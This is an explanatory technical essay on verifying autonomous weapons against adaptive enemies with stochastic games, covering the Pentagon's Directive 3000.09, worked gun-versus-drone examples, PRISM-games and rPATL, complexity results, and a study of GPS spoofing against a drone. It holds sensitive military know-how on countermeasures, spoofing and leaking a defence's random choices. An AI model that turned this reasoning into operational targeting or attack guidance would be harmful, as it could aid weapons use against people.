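# Stochastic games and probabilistic model checking for autonomous weapons facing an unknown enemy

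## Three ways to model an enemy that cannot be tested

Probabilistic model checking verifies a system by calculation. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, including the random events that affect it, and a program examines every state of the model to compute the probability that a stated property holds, for example that an air-defence gun stops a drone before it reaches its target. The method works best when the system's surroundings behave regularly. But a weapon faces an enemy who hides equipment and tactics from its builders and changes both to defeat the weapon. Stochastic games, which model two or more decision-makers and random outcomes, include that enemy in the calculation.

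The problem is most pressing for autonomous weapons, which US policy defines as those that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from this definition. There may be no operator to notice that the enemy is trying something new, so the people who approve the weapon have to judge beforehand how it will fare against an opponent whose machines they have never handled.

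### What the Pentagon asks for

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to put a weapon through verification, validation and realistic testing. These measures must give "sufficient confidence" that it will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In the original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the same measures "will ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries, and the clause does not mention countermeasures.

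Read literally, the 2012 sentence was impossible to satisfy, because no amount of testing can ensure anything about an opponent who is free to try something new. An engineer can satisfy the 2023 sentence, but only after somebody has decided how much confidence is sufficient and which countermeasures count as realistic. The policy paragraph doesn't specify either. Elsewhere, the directive makes the department's research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so officials evidently expected someone to set numbers.

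The choice of countermeasures also affects whether a weapon needs new approval. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 rules, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs new senior approval, once before development and again before fielding, if the countermeasures its makers expect are different enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed platform or an occupied installation against sudden or massed attack are exempt from this review, provided they engage objects and not people. A gun that shoots down drones over a base would usually be exempt, but the requirement of sufficient confidence and the duty to monitor its surroundings for changes that call for more testing would still apply.

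All this may be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, as news coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a new text. Outside proposals over the summer dealt mainly with definitions. CSIS wanted "autonomous weapon system" to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the munition that strikes them, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured a more modest update. A wider definition would bring more systems under the clause about adaptive adversaries.

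That clause, or something like it, will probably survive any rewriting. The White House memorandum requires AI adopted by the armed forces to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". An enemy's main aim is to push a weapon outside those conditions.

### Why the enemy's systems stay off the test range

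The most obvious obstacle to testing enemy weapons is that the defender does not own them. A wreck or a captured drone helps, but it shows only the hardware and code as they were on the day it was lost. CSIS describes Russia as refining its autonomous V2U drone in combat and learning from every engagement, so a drone captured in spring may be a poor guide to the version used in autumn. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Testing a defence against each type would take an opponent years, and the list would keep changing in the meantime.

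Stand-ins can partly replace the enemy in tests. A range crew can build a jammer of a given power, point it at a radar and count the misses. The White House has asked for plans for a dedicated AI test range, and has separately told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. Better intelligence would make the stand-ins more accurate. But both efforts mostly concern what the enemy's equipment can do. Range tests cannot establish how often or when the enemy will use it, because the enemy has yet to decide and may do so after watching the defender's weapon at work.

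So the two kinds of ignorance need separate treatment. A small example keeps them apart.

### Radar, optics, jamming and smoke

A point-defence system, a short-range weapon that protects one place, can guide its shot by radar (R) or by an optical sensor (O). An incoming drone can jam the radar (J) or release smoke (S). The probability of stopping the drone depends on both choices. The numbers in this example are invented.

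| | Enemy jams (J) | Enemy uses smoke (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses radar (R) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Defender uses optics (O) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Jamming ruins the radar but does little to the optics, and smoke does the reverse. Trials against stand-ins for the enemy might supply numbers like the four inside the table. The table does not show how often the enemy jams.

A *state* is everything the model includes about the situation at one moment: the drone is approaching, it is down, or it has got through. An *action* is something a player can do in a state. The defender, whose system is being verified, is player 1 in the formulas and can pick R or O; the enemy is player 2 and can pick J or S. A *strategy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability distribution over actions, based on what has happened so far. *Chance* covers everything in the model that is determined by fixed probabilities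 rather than by a player, such as whether an optically guided shot through smoke hits.

When nobody has anything left to decide, the model is a *Markov chain*: a set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to the others. Suppose the defence has time for two shots, always uses optics, and faces a drone that always uses smoke. Work backwards. If only the second shot remains, the probability of success is 0.4. Before the first shot it is

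0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64,

because the first shot succeeds with probability 0.4, and in the other 0.6 of cases the second shot gets its chance. (The sum treats the shots as independent. A cloud that thickened between them would spoil it, and the modeller would need an extra state for thick smoke.) The general rule has the same shape. Write p(s) for the probability of eventually stopping the drone from state s, and P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′. Then

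p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) p(s′), summed over all next states s′,

with p equal to 1 once the drone is down and 0 once it has got through. A model checker solves one such equation for every state.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required tests after a software change to identify new operating states and any changes in the weapon's "state transition matrix", the table of which state can follow which. A Markov chain adds a probability to each cell of this table.

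A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, has one decision-maker and random outcomes. If the defence uses optics for both shots and the drone chooses between jamming and smoke each time, the enemy is the only decision-maker, and the verifier calculates the result for the choices that hurt the defence most. With one shot left, the defence's probability of success is 0.8 against jamming and 0.4 against smoke, so the worst case is 0.4. Before the first shot, it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 if the drone jams and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 if it uses smoke. The lower figure, 0.64, is a *guarantee*, meaning that the defence's probability of success is at least that high whatever the enemy does within the model. The always-smoke drone gives the same figure because smoke is the enemy's better choice at both steps, but the guarantee holds against every pattern of jamming and smoke, including patterns that depend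 on how the first shot went.

If the defender also has choices left to make, the model has two decision-makers and is a stochastic game. Model checkers such as PRISM-games handle these games, starting with the turn-based kind, in which one player moves at a time.

### The worst enemy, the average enemy and a mixture

Go back to a single shot, and suppose the defender has to commit to one mode. What probability of success may the defender claim?

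In *worst-case verification* the enemy may take any action in the model, and the verifier reports the lowest result. Radar guarantees 0.3, since the enemy can jam it, and optics guarantees 0.4, since the enemy can use smoke. Optics is therefore the best fixed mode. The method's main appeal is that it needs no information about the enemy's habits, which may be secret. It does need a list of the enemy's possible actions and the four probabilities. The guarantee covers only the listed actions, so it would not apply if the drone arrived with a laser that blinds the optical sensor, which the model does not include.

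Critics often complain that worst-case figures describe an opponent nobody will meet. A real enemy runs short of smoke canisters, misjudges the defence, or keeps jamming out of habit. An engineer who designs against a perfect opponent may reject a useful weapon or add expensive protection it does not need.

*Average-case verification* answers the complaint by turning the enemy into a fixed distribution. Suppose analysts estimate that the enemy jams four times in five. Such an estimate is a *prior*, a probability distribution assigned before the encounter, and it might rest on combat records, trials or expert judgement. Optics then succeeds with probability

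0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72,

and radar with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. The enemy has stopped being a player. The model treats jamming as it would treat bad weather, and with the defender's mode fixed as well, what remains is a Markov chain.

The defender picks optics either way, so here the estimate changes the claim but not the weapon's mode. This is partly luck, because the best choice depends on the probability of jamming, q. Optics succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.4q and radar with probability 0.9 − 0.6q, so radar is better whenever q is below 0.5. If the analysts had estimated q at 0.2, radar would have looked much better, at 0.78 against 0.48. A defender who then chose radar would have had a guaranteed success probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4, and would have found this out only when the enemy began to jam.

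The formula also shows how much the result depends on the estimate of q. Suppose the approving officials require a success probability of at least 0.7. The system falls far short in the worst case, but passes in the average case if q is at least 0.75. If the enemy jams three times in five, the success probability drops to 0.64, and a handful of observed attacks would hardly be enough to tell that rate from four in five. If the enemy stops jamming, the probability drops to 0.4.

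Between these lies the *mixed model*, a stochastic game in which some of what the enemy side does is free choice and some is chance. Suppose, with another invented number, that a manufacturing fault disables the smoke dispenser on one drone in four, so that those drones can only jam. The other three in four choose freely, and the verifier assumes they choose smoke. Optics now guarantees

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

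This is still a guarantee, because it holds for every choice the enemy has in the model. It is higher than 0.4 because the verifier assigns a probability to dispenser faults instead of letting the enemy choose them, and it depends on that assumption. If the enemy checks the dispensers before launch and holds back the faulty drones, faults are no longer random, and the guarantee returns to 0.4.

The mixed model seems to me the most natural reading of the Pentagon's clause, though the directive prescribes no mathematics.

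A model that fixes how often the enemy jams is hard to reconcile with an *adaptive* adversary, since an enemy who sees the defence relying on optics has good reason to switch to smoke. A model that lets the enemy do anything is equally hard to reconcile with "realistic and practicable". Together, the words suggest a model in which the enemy chooses freely from a limited list of countermeasures and probabilities describe what the enemy cannot control.

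Verifiers who agree on that form can still disagree on the number. With the same weapon and the same four test results, a verifier can claim 0.4 if they assume nothing about the enemy's choice, or 0.72 if they trust one estimate of it. Further trials of the weapon would not close this gap of 0.32, because it comes entirely from the verifier's assumptions about the enemy.

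## Separating the enemy's choices from chance

A verifier must decide which parts of the enemy's behaviour are choices and which are chance before claiming a probability of 0.4, 0.72 or anything in between. A turn-based stochastic game makes that judgement explicit because it assigns every state to the defender, the enemy or chance.

### Who owns each state

The player who owns the current state chooses the next one, knowing all earlier moves. In states that belong to chance, fixed probabilities determine the next state. Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013) set out the methods behind the tool PRISM-games in *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems*. They attach the probabilities to the players' actions instead of giving chance its own states, but both layouts lead to the same results.

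Write v(s) for the *value* of state s: the highest probability of stopping the drone that the defender can guarantee from there, which is also the lowest to which the enemy can hold it. The owner determines the equation:

- defender's state: v(s) = max v(s′)
- enemy's state: v(s) = min v(s′)
- chance state: v(s) = Σ P(s, s′) v(s′)

Here s′ ranges over the possible next states. The equation for chance states and the values of 1 and 0 for the two endings are the same as in the Markov chain. If the defender's choices are fixed, only the minimum and the weighted average remain, and the model is an MDP.

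Chen and colleagues rely on a theorem that one number describes both what the defender can secure and what the enemy can enforce. For any threshold probability, either the defender can ensure at least that probability or the enemy can keep the defender below it.

### Two shots by hand

If the defence has time for two shots and the drone sees whether the gun is using radar or optics before choosing jamming or smoke, the model has 16 states. Each shot needs one defender state, two enemy states (one for each gun mode) and four chance states (one for each cell in the table of success probabilities), which makes 14 for two shots. The other two states are the possible endings.

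*Value iteration* solves the equations by repetition. The program starts by giving the state "drone down" the number 1 and every other state 0. It then recalculates every state's number from the previous numbers, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. Each pass is called a sweep.

| Sweep | States that change | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance, both shots | radar/jam 0.3, radar/smoke 0.9, optics/jam 0.8, optics/smoke 0.4 |
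| 2 | Enemy, both shots | after radar 0.3, after optics 0.4 |
| 3 | Defender, both shots | 0.4 |
| 4 | Chance, first shot | radar/jam 0.58, radar/smoke 0.94, optics/jam 0.88, optics/smoke 0.64 |
| 5 | Enemy, first shot | after radar 0.58, after optics 0.64 |
| 6 | Defender, first shot | 0.64 |

By the third sweep, the program has computed the value of a single shot, 0.4. In the fourth, the values of the first shot's chance states begin to include the second shot. The value of optics against smoke, for example, rises from 0.4 to 0.64. A seventh sweep would not change any of the values.

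The result equals the guarantee for a gun that can only use optics. Being able to switch to radar does not improve the guarantee here, because the drone detects the switch and jams the radar.

If the gun instead sees the countermeasure before it picks a mode, it uses optics against jamming and succeeds with probability 0.8, or radar against smoke and succeeds with probability 0.9. The enemy therefore prefers to jam, so one shot guarantees a success probability of 0.8, and two shots guarantee 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Changing only the order of moves doubles the one-shot guarantee.

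The equipment determines which order is realistic. A drone with a warning receiver can detect a radar's transmissions but not an optical sensor, which only receives, so the drone might know the gun's mode before it releases any smoke. A verifier who is unsure of the order can let the enemy move second, because extra information never harms the player who has it in a zero-sum game. If neither side sees the other's choice in time, the model has to let them choose simultaneously.

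### When to stop iterating

The numbers for the two-shot game stop changing after six sweeps because play never returns to an earlier state. Other models contain loops, as when a drone circles out of range or a gun reloads and tries again. The numbers then approach the answer without reaching it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop.

The version of PRISM-games that Chen and colleagues tested stops when no state's value has changed by more than a small threshold since the last sweep. This rule takes little computation, and in the models they plotted, each tenfold reduction in the threshold added roughly the same number of sweeps.

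But a small change between sweeps does not prove that the estimate is close to the true value. Suppose that on each pass the gun has one chance in a thousand of hitting the drone, the drone has one chance in a thousand of getting through, and otherwise it circles back. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the true value is 0.5. The first sweep moves the estimate from 0 to 0.001. A program with a threshold of 0.01 would stop there and report 0.001. A threshold of one in a million would give a much better estimate, but the error could still be nearly 500 times the threshold.

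When value iteration starts from zero, it approaches the answer from below, and the number after k sweeps is what the defender can guarantee within k moves. Stopping early therefore understates the guarantee, which may waste money but does not hide the danger. If the engineer instead asks for the probability that the drone gets *through*, the program still starts from zero, so stopping early understates the danger. With a loose stopping threshold, it can report a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster when the true chance is one in two.

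One remedy is to run a second calculation that starts at 1 and decreases, and to stop when the two results are close, but the second calculation can get stuck above the true value. Suppose the gun can either fire, with success probability 0.4, or hold fire and return to the same state. The probability v of stopping the drone then satisfies v = max(v, 0.4), but so does every number from 0.4 to 1. The true value is the smallest solution, 0.4, because a gun that holds fire forever never stops the drone. The second calculation stays at 1 because 1 is also a solution.

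In 2018 Kelmendi and three colleagues published a stopping rule for stochastic games that handles loops in which play could remain forever. The program finds these loops and lowers the upper bound to the best result the defender can get by leaving. Anyone given a guarantee from a model with such loops can reasonably ask which stopping rule produced it.

### Putting the question to PRISM-games

PRISM-games extends PRISM, a model checker for Markov chains and MDPs. An engineer describes the system in a text file as a set of modules, each with variables and commands that change them. One command for the gun and the drone might be:

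`[smoke] turn=2 & mode=2 -> 0.4 : (turn'=0) + 0.6 : (turn'=1) & (shots'=shots-1);`

When it is the enemy's turn and the gun is using optics, the action *smoke* has a 0.4 probability of ending the engagement with the drone down. Otherwise the turn goes back to the defender, who has one fewer shot. Another part of the file lists the players and the modules or actions each controls, with *smoke* assigned to the enemy. The program then builds every state the commands can reach.

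The 2013 version rejected any model in which two players chose at the same time. According to the PRISM website, the tool now lets players choose simultaneously in version 3.0, and it also handles turn-based games with clocks. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) mentions UPPAAL Stratego as another tool that computes strategies for stochastic games.

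The engineer states the requirement in a logic called rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. For the two-shot defence, a requirement could be:

⟨⟨defence⟩⟩ P≥0.6 [ F down ]

The formula means that the defence has a strategy σ such that, for every strategy τ of the other players, the probability Pr(σ, τ) of eventually reaching a state labelled *down* is at least 0.6. The double angle brackets contain the *coalition*, the players who cooperate to meet the requirement, and F stands for "eventually". In the two-shot game where the enemy sees the mode first, the value is 0.64, so the requirement holds, but it would fail with a threshold of 0.7. The engineer can also write Pmax=? to get the value itself.

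The defence's strategy comes before "for every opposing strategy" in the guarantee, so the guarantee holds even if the enemy knows that strategy. The strategy can still react to events. If the gun detects the countermeasure before choosing a sensor, the rule "optics against jamming, radar against smoke" guarantees 0.8 for one shot, even if the enemy knows the rule.

Chen and colleagues check such a requirement by merging the coalition into one player and everyone else into another. In a model of a weapon, this turns three enemy drones with poor radio links into a single, perfectly coordinated opponent. A civilian aircraft in the model also becomes part of that opponent unless the engineer models its behaviour as random.

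rPATL can also express deadlines, conditions such as avoiding a hazard until the system reaches its goal, and expected costs, for instance the number of interceptors a defence uses. For costs, the engineer has to say what an engagement counts for if it never reaches the goal. Chen and colleagues allow three answers, which are zero, infinity and whatever the cost had come to along the way. A defence that counted failed engagements as zero would look thrifty whenever it failed.

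The number of states in a model is usually the practical limit. On a 2.8 GHz PC, the 2013 version built and checked a sensor-network model of about 100,000 states in under ten seconds. An electricity-sharing model with 6.2 million states took three and a half minutes to build and nearly eighteen more to check. Each yes-or-no fact added to a model of a battle can double the number of states, so twenty such facts can produce about a million states.

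### How hard the games are to solve

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a program can always solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size. MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, but as of October 2026 it was still an open question whether turn-based stochastic games can be too.

Value iteration may need around 2ⁿ sweeps when the chance of leaving a loop is one in 2ⁿ. Writing that probability down takes only n binary digits, so the running time can be exponential in the size of the input. Better methods existed, but in July 2026 researchers were still refining subexponential bounds, which lie between polynomial and exponential. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) is one example.

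In October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) improved sharply on earlier results with an algorithm that solves these games exactly in quasipolynomial time. The exponent in the running time is not fixed, as it would be for a polynomial-time algorithm, but it grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of states.

Their method treats a sweep of value iteration as a function that takes a list of numbers, one per state, and returns a new list. The solution is the list that the function leaves unchanged. The algorithm keeps a box that must contain the solution, with a lower and upper bound for each state, instead of sweeping repeatedly. In each round, it works out which bound it can safely move inwards for each state and narrows every range by an eighth. To find the safe bounds, it solves smaller problems with half as many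 states and combines many weak answers by majority vote.

OpenAI reached similar results at the same time. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) describes the company's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on the night of 6 October. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which indexes some of them, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games. Soleymani and Farina note that OpenAI's algorithms use the special structure of games, whereas their own algorithm applies to a wider class of functions.

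None of this gives a polynomial-time algorithm, and Soleymani and Farina describe whether one exists as a central open problem. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, say the same of mean-payoff games, in which two players move along a network forever and compete over the average payoff. Those games contain no randomness, and a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games would also solve them.

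The new bounds change little for a verifier so far. With a million states, a bound whose exponent grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of states still allows more steps than any computer could take.

Checking an answer is easier than finding it. Along with the value, the solver can output an optimal strategy for the defender, which for a goal like stopping the drone needs only one fixed action per state. Anyone can put that strategy into the model, leaving the enemy as the only decision-maker, and solve the resulting MDP in polynomial time. An approving authority can therefore confirm a contractor's guarantee without trusting the contractor's solver, although it would still have to trust the model.

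### Turning a choice into chance

A guarantee like 0.64 assumes that the enemy makes the most damaging choice in every state it controls, so the probability covers only chance. Readers often mistake it for a forecast that allows for the enemy's likely behaviour. If the model is right, at least 64 in every 100 engagements should succeed on average against the worst possible opponent, and more against one that makes mistakes.

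So a model becomes more moderate when the modeller models as random something the enemy might have decided, not merely because it contains probabilities. A short proof shows that this change can never lower the computed value.

Let T be the set of all enemy strategies in the original game. The modeller picks some of the enemy's states and replaces the choice in each with a fixed distribution over the same actions. Let T′ be the set of strategies that follow those distributions in the converted states and are free elsewhere. Every strategy in T′ is also in T, because the enemy could always have rolled the same dice voluntarily. For any defender strategy σ, therefore,

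min over τ in T′ of Pr(σ, τ) ≥ min over τ in T of Pr(σ, τ),

since a minimum over fewer options cannot be smaller. The inequality holds for every σ, so it still holds when the defender picks the best σ on each side. The left side is then the value of the new game and the right side the value of the old one.

The two values can be equal, for instance if the distribution always picks the enemy's best action. By the same argument, letting the enemy decide a chance event can never raise the value. The full worst case is therefore a lower bound on the value of every mixed model with the same actions and trial results, and a verifier can report how far each assumption raises the value above that bound.

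The modeller also has to say how often chance acts. Return to the drones with a one-in-four chance of a broken smoke dispenser, and give the defence two shots with optics. A broken dispenser stays broken, so the model should settle the fault once per drone. A drone that can only jam is stopped with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and a working one with probability 0.64, so the guarantee is

0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.72.

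The average-case figure for a single shot was also 0.72, by coincidence. If the modeller mistakenly determines the fault again before each shot, the single-shot guarantee of 0.5 applies twice and the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The extra 0.03 arises because this model allows dispensers to break and recover between shots.

Mechanical faults are easy to treat as chance, provided the enemy cannot screen them out. Human error, habit and poor training are harder to classify, because an enemy can correct them once they put it at a disadvantage. A modeller who is confident that a fault occurs by chance but unsure of its exact rate can give the rate a range instead of a single figure.

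### A drone that cannot trust its position

Elfar and colleagues at Duke University studied a case in which the enemy's choices are hidden as well as hostile. The defender is a drone that must visit targets while avoiding hazard zones, and an attacker may be falsifying the drone's satellite-navigation signal. A human operator can check the drone's position by examining its camera feed, a check the researchers call a geolocation task.

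Large errors in the drone's instrument readings would set off detectors, so the modelled attacker adds only small ones. When the instruments show the drone flying north, it may actually be flying north-west, north or north-east. The errors add up, so after a few moves the drone can be over a hazard zone while its instruments show open ground.

Standard tools cannot handle this directly, because they compute strategies for players who see the whole state. In a straightforward model the drone would steer by its true position, which is the very thing the attacker is hiding, and the resulting guarantee would be worthless. The Duke team solved the problem by changing the order of events, in what they call a *delayed-action game*:

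1. The drone makes several moves in a row, and the model stores them in a queue.
2. When the operator attempts a check, the attacker goes through the queue and picks a true direction for each stored move.
3. Chance decides whether the check succeeds, with a probability that depends on both the believed and the true position. After a success, the drone knows where it is and the queue empties. After a failure, the model discards the attacker's picks, and the drone carries on with its old belief.

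This works because, as in the example of the gun and the smoke, a player who moves first cannot react to what the other does later. The drone plans its route before the attacker moves, so it cannot base the route on the attacker's moves. Elfar and colleagues proved that, for the same moves, the rearranged game gives the same probabilities as the hidden-information game at every point where the drone's true position is known. They could then run the rearranged game in PRISM-games without modifying the tool.

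The test map was an eight-by-eight grid. The team split the mission into smaller games, each starting where a successful check had established the drone's position. In each game, the tool searched for the flight plan most likely to avoid hazards until a successful check at an acceptable location.

The best time to check depended on when the attack could begin. In the opening game, it was the fourth move if the attacker could interfere after the second move, and the third move if the attacker could start after the first. In that second case, by the sixth move no flight plan avoided the hazards.

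The team then fixed the drone's strategies and joined the small games together. This produced an MDP in which only the attacker made decisions. The tool then calculated the probability that the drone would reach its target within a given number of geolocation tasks. With fewer than three tasks, the attacker could always prevent the drone from arriving. With three, the probability of arrival was between 33.7% and 94.4%.

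The 33.7% is a guarantee because it assumes the attacker always makes the most damaging choice. The 94.4% assumes the attacker's choices suit the drone as well as possible, so it is neither a forecast nor the figure for a flight without an attack. Better data on how well operators recognise landmarks would change both numbers, but a gap would remain because the attacker could still choose what to do.

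Even the lower figure depends on limits that a real attacker might ignore. The model forbids interference during at least the first move, a rule the researchers added to stop the drone from bouncing around its target forever. They also based the success probabilities of the checks on features of the map; the experiments with human operators are in a separate paper. The 33.7% is best read as a demonstration of the method rather than an estimate for any actual drone.

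Building the game also takes a lot of computation. With attacks possible after the first move, one of the small games had 11,608 states when the drone planned four moves ahead and 876,550 when it planned seven. The seven-move version took almost four minutes to build but only six seconds to solve. Splitting the mission kept the combined model to 6,212 states.

The delay also gives the modelled attacker an unrealistic advantage, because it picks its moves after seeing the drone's whole stretch of flight, including moves that a real attacker would have to guess. Elfar and colleagues accept this because they want protection against the worst case anyway, but they warn that the resulting strategies are conservative and that some systems may have no feasible strategy. An engineer who finds no feasible strategy can improve the system, perhaps with a second navigation sensor, or can give the modelled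 attacker less freedom and defend that assumption to whoever approves the drone.

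## Simultaneous moves and randomised defence

In a turn-based model one side must move last, and in the gun-and-drone example the order alone determines whether one shot guarantees a success probability of 0.4 or 0.8. Many engagements fit neither order because both sides commit within about a second of each other. In a *concurrent stochastic game* (CSG), which models such engagements, the players choose at the same moment without seeing each other's choice. The defender can then often do better by choosing at random.

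### A matrix at every state

A CSG has a set of states, a list of actions for each player in each state, and a table of probabilities. If the defender picks action a and the enemy picks action b in state s, the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, b, s′). Both players then see what happened and choose again. A turn-based game is a special case in which only one player has a real choice in each state, and an MDP is a turn-based game in which that player is always the same.

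The maximum and minimum of the turn-based equations do not work here, since nobody moves second. The program instead builds a matrix for each state, with a row for each of the defender's actions and a column for each of the enemy's:

z(a, b) = Σ P(s, a, b, s′) v(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Each entry is the probability of success if the players pick that row and column now and play as well as possible afterwards. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such matrix has a value, provided both players may randomise. A *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints contain no products or powers of the unknowns, finds this value. The unknowns are the number v and the probability x(a) of each defender action:

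maximise v, subject to Σ x(a) z(a, b) ≥ v for every enemy action b, with every x(a) ≥ 0 and Σ x(a) = 1.

Each constraint requires the defender's mix to achieve at least v against one enemy action. A mix that satisfies every constraint also achieves at least v against any random mixture of enemy actions, because an average of numbers that are all at least v is at least v.

*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes how PRISM-games applies this. The tool uses value iteration, but solves a linear program for each state instead of taking a maximum or minimum. It updates the values of all the states in one sweep, then repeats. If the property limits the number of moves, the answer is exact after that many sweeps. Without a limit, the 2020 version could not determine how far its values were from the exact answer when it stopped.

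The output also includes a strategy. In a CSG, the defender may need a probability distribution over actions in each state instead of one fixed action. If the number of moves is limited, the distribution may also need to change with the number of moves left.

### One shot and two

For a single shot, the matrix is simply the table of four success probabilities. Let x be the probability that the gun uses radar. Its chance of stopping the drone is

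- against jamming: 0.3x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8 − 0.5x
- against smoke: 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.5x

Choosing radar more often raises the probability of stopping a drone that uses smoke and lowers it for a drone that jams, so the lower of the two probabilities is highest where they are equal, at x = 0.4. A gun that picks radar with probability 0.4 and optics with probability 0.6 stops the drone with probability 0.6, whichever countermeasure the drone uses. No other mix guarantees more, because if the drone jams half the time and uses smoke the other half, radar and optics each stop it with probability 0.6.

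With two shots, the first shot's matrix has to include the value of the second, which is 0.6:

| | Enemy jams | Enemy uses smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| Optics | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 |

The same mix of 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.84 in both columns. The turn-based guarantee for two shots was 0.64.

The gun has to draw its mode again before the second shot. If it kept the same mode for both shots, a drone that recognised the mode from the first shot could counter it on the second, and the best guarantee would drop to about 0.75. The exact proportions matter less, since a gun that used each mode half the time, drawing afresh for every shot, would still guarantee 0.55 per shot.

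To enter this model in the tool, an engineer writes one command for each pair of actions, in a notation introduced by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *PRISM-games 3.0*. For radar against jamming it could be:

`[radar,jam] shots>0 & !down -> 0.3 : (down'=true) + 0.7 : (shots'=shots-1);`

The earlier turn-based command had a single action in the square brackets and a variable to record whose turn it was.

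### Keeping the draw secret

The 0.6 is an average over the gun's random choice of sensor mode. Once the gun has chosen, its chance of success depends on the mode and the countermeasure, and may be as low as 0.3. The average will not reassure an officer who sees the gun select radar against a jamming drone, and an inquiry may later ask why the gun used the worse sensor. The correct explanation is that the gun chose radar at random, though people may not like it.

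The average-case figure of 0.72 depended on a distribution over the enemy's choices. Here the engineer sets the probabilities of the defence's choices, and can check them by inspecting the software and counting draws on a test range. Randomising therefore raises the one-shot guarantee from 0.4 to 0.6 without any information about the enemy's habits.

Randomised defence requires secrecy. The enemy may know that the gun uses radar 40% of the time, but must not know whether it will use radar for the next shot. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes this in terms of information theory. A random choice creates information, and the model assumes that none of it reaches the other player before that player moves.

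Suppose it does. The drone then jams whenever the gun has drawn radar and releases smoke whenever it has drawn optics, so the gun succeeds with probability

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36.

A gun that always used optics would guarantee 0.4. Once the enemy can read the draw, randomising is worse than being predictable.

Partial leaks do less harm. If the drone learns the draw in a fraction ℓ of engagements, and is equally likely to learn it for either mode, the mix guarantees 0.6 − 0.24ℓ. That guarantee stays above 0.4 as long as the drone learns fewer than five draws in six.

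A warning receiver on the drone may reveal the gun's choice by picking up the radar in time. The gun could hide its choice by keeping the radar transmitting even when it aims by optics, but this would reveal its position. The choice could also leak through software, because many programs compute their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. An enemy who captures a gun and recovers the seed might predict every later draw, and perhaps the draws of other guns that share the seed. Alternating between radar and optics would look balanced in the records, but an enemy who noticed the pattern could hold the gun to an average of 0.35.

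The engineer can inspect the generator, but cannot inspect the drone's receiver or measure how quickly it reacts. The claim of 0.6 therefore depends on an assumption about what the enemy can sense, though it needs no estimate of what the enemy prefers to do. A verifier with little evidence for that assumption should report 0.4, using optics only, and treat 0.6 as the figure for a drone that cannot read the gun's mode in time.

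### Radio jamming and intrusion detection

Jamming is a natural use for simultaneous models. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, a 2018 conference paper, took an existing model of a cognitive radio, which sends on channels that other users have left idle. Each channel is occupied or idle for one time slot and can then change at random. In every slot the radio picks a channel to send on, and an attacker picks one to jam. The researchers asked PRISM-games for

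⟨⟨user⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F sent ≥ slots/2 ],

the highest probability with which the radio can get at least half its messages through, whatever the attacker does. The tool also produced a strategy that achieves it.

The team reported model sizes and running times but not the success probabilities. With 25 slots, the model had 46,801 states and 6.9 million transitions (possible moves from one state to another), and the tool solved it in about three minutes. In the later study, Kwiatkowska and colleagues checked a version with six channels and 12 slots in under three seconds.

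A simplified case shows why the radio has to randomise. Suppose there are four channels, all permanently idle. If the jammer sees the radio's choice before acting, it blocks every message. If they choose simultaneously and the radio picks a channel at random for each message, each message gets through with probability 0.75, and at least three out of six get through with probability 0.96. An engineer using a turn-based model in which the jammer moves second would conclude that the radio was useless.

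The intrusion-detection study concerns a computer network. A defender has several libraries of detection software, each of which recognises only some attacks, and chooses one to run in each round. The attacker simultaneously chooses an attack, and undetected attacks cause different amounts of damage. This time the property is an expected cost,

⟨⟨policy⟩⟩ Rmin=? [ F r = rounds ],

the lowest expected total damage the defender can guarantee by the end of the last round. The researchers computed the best policy for this total and another for the damage in one specified round.

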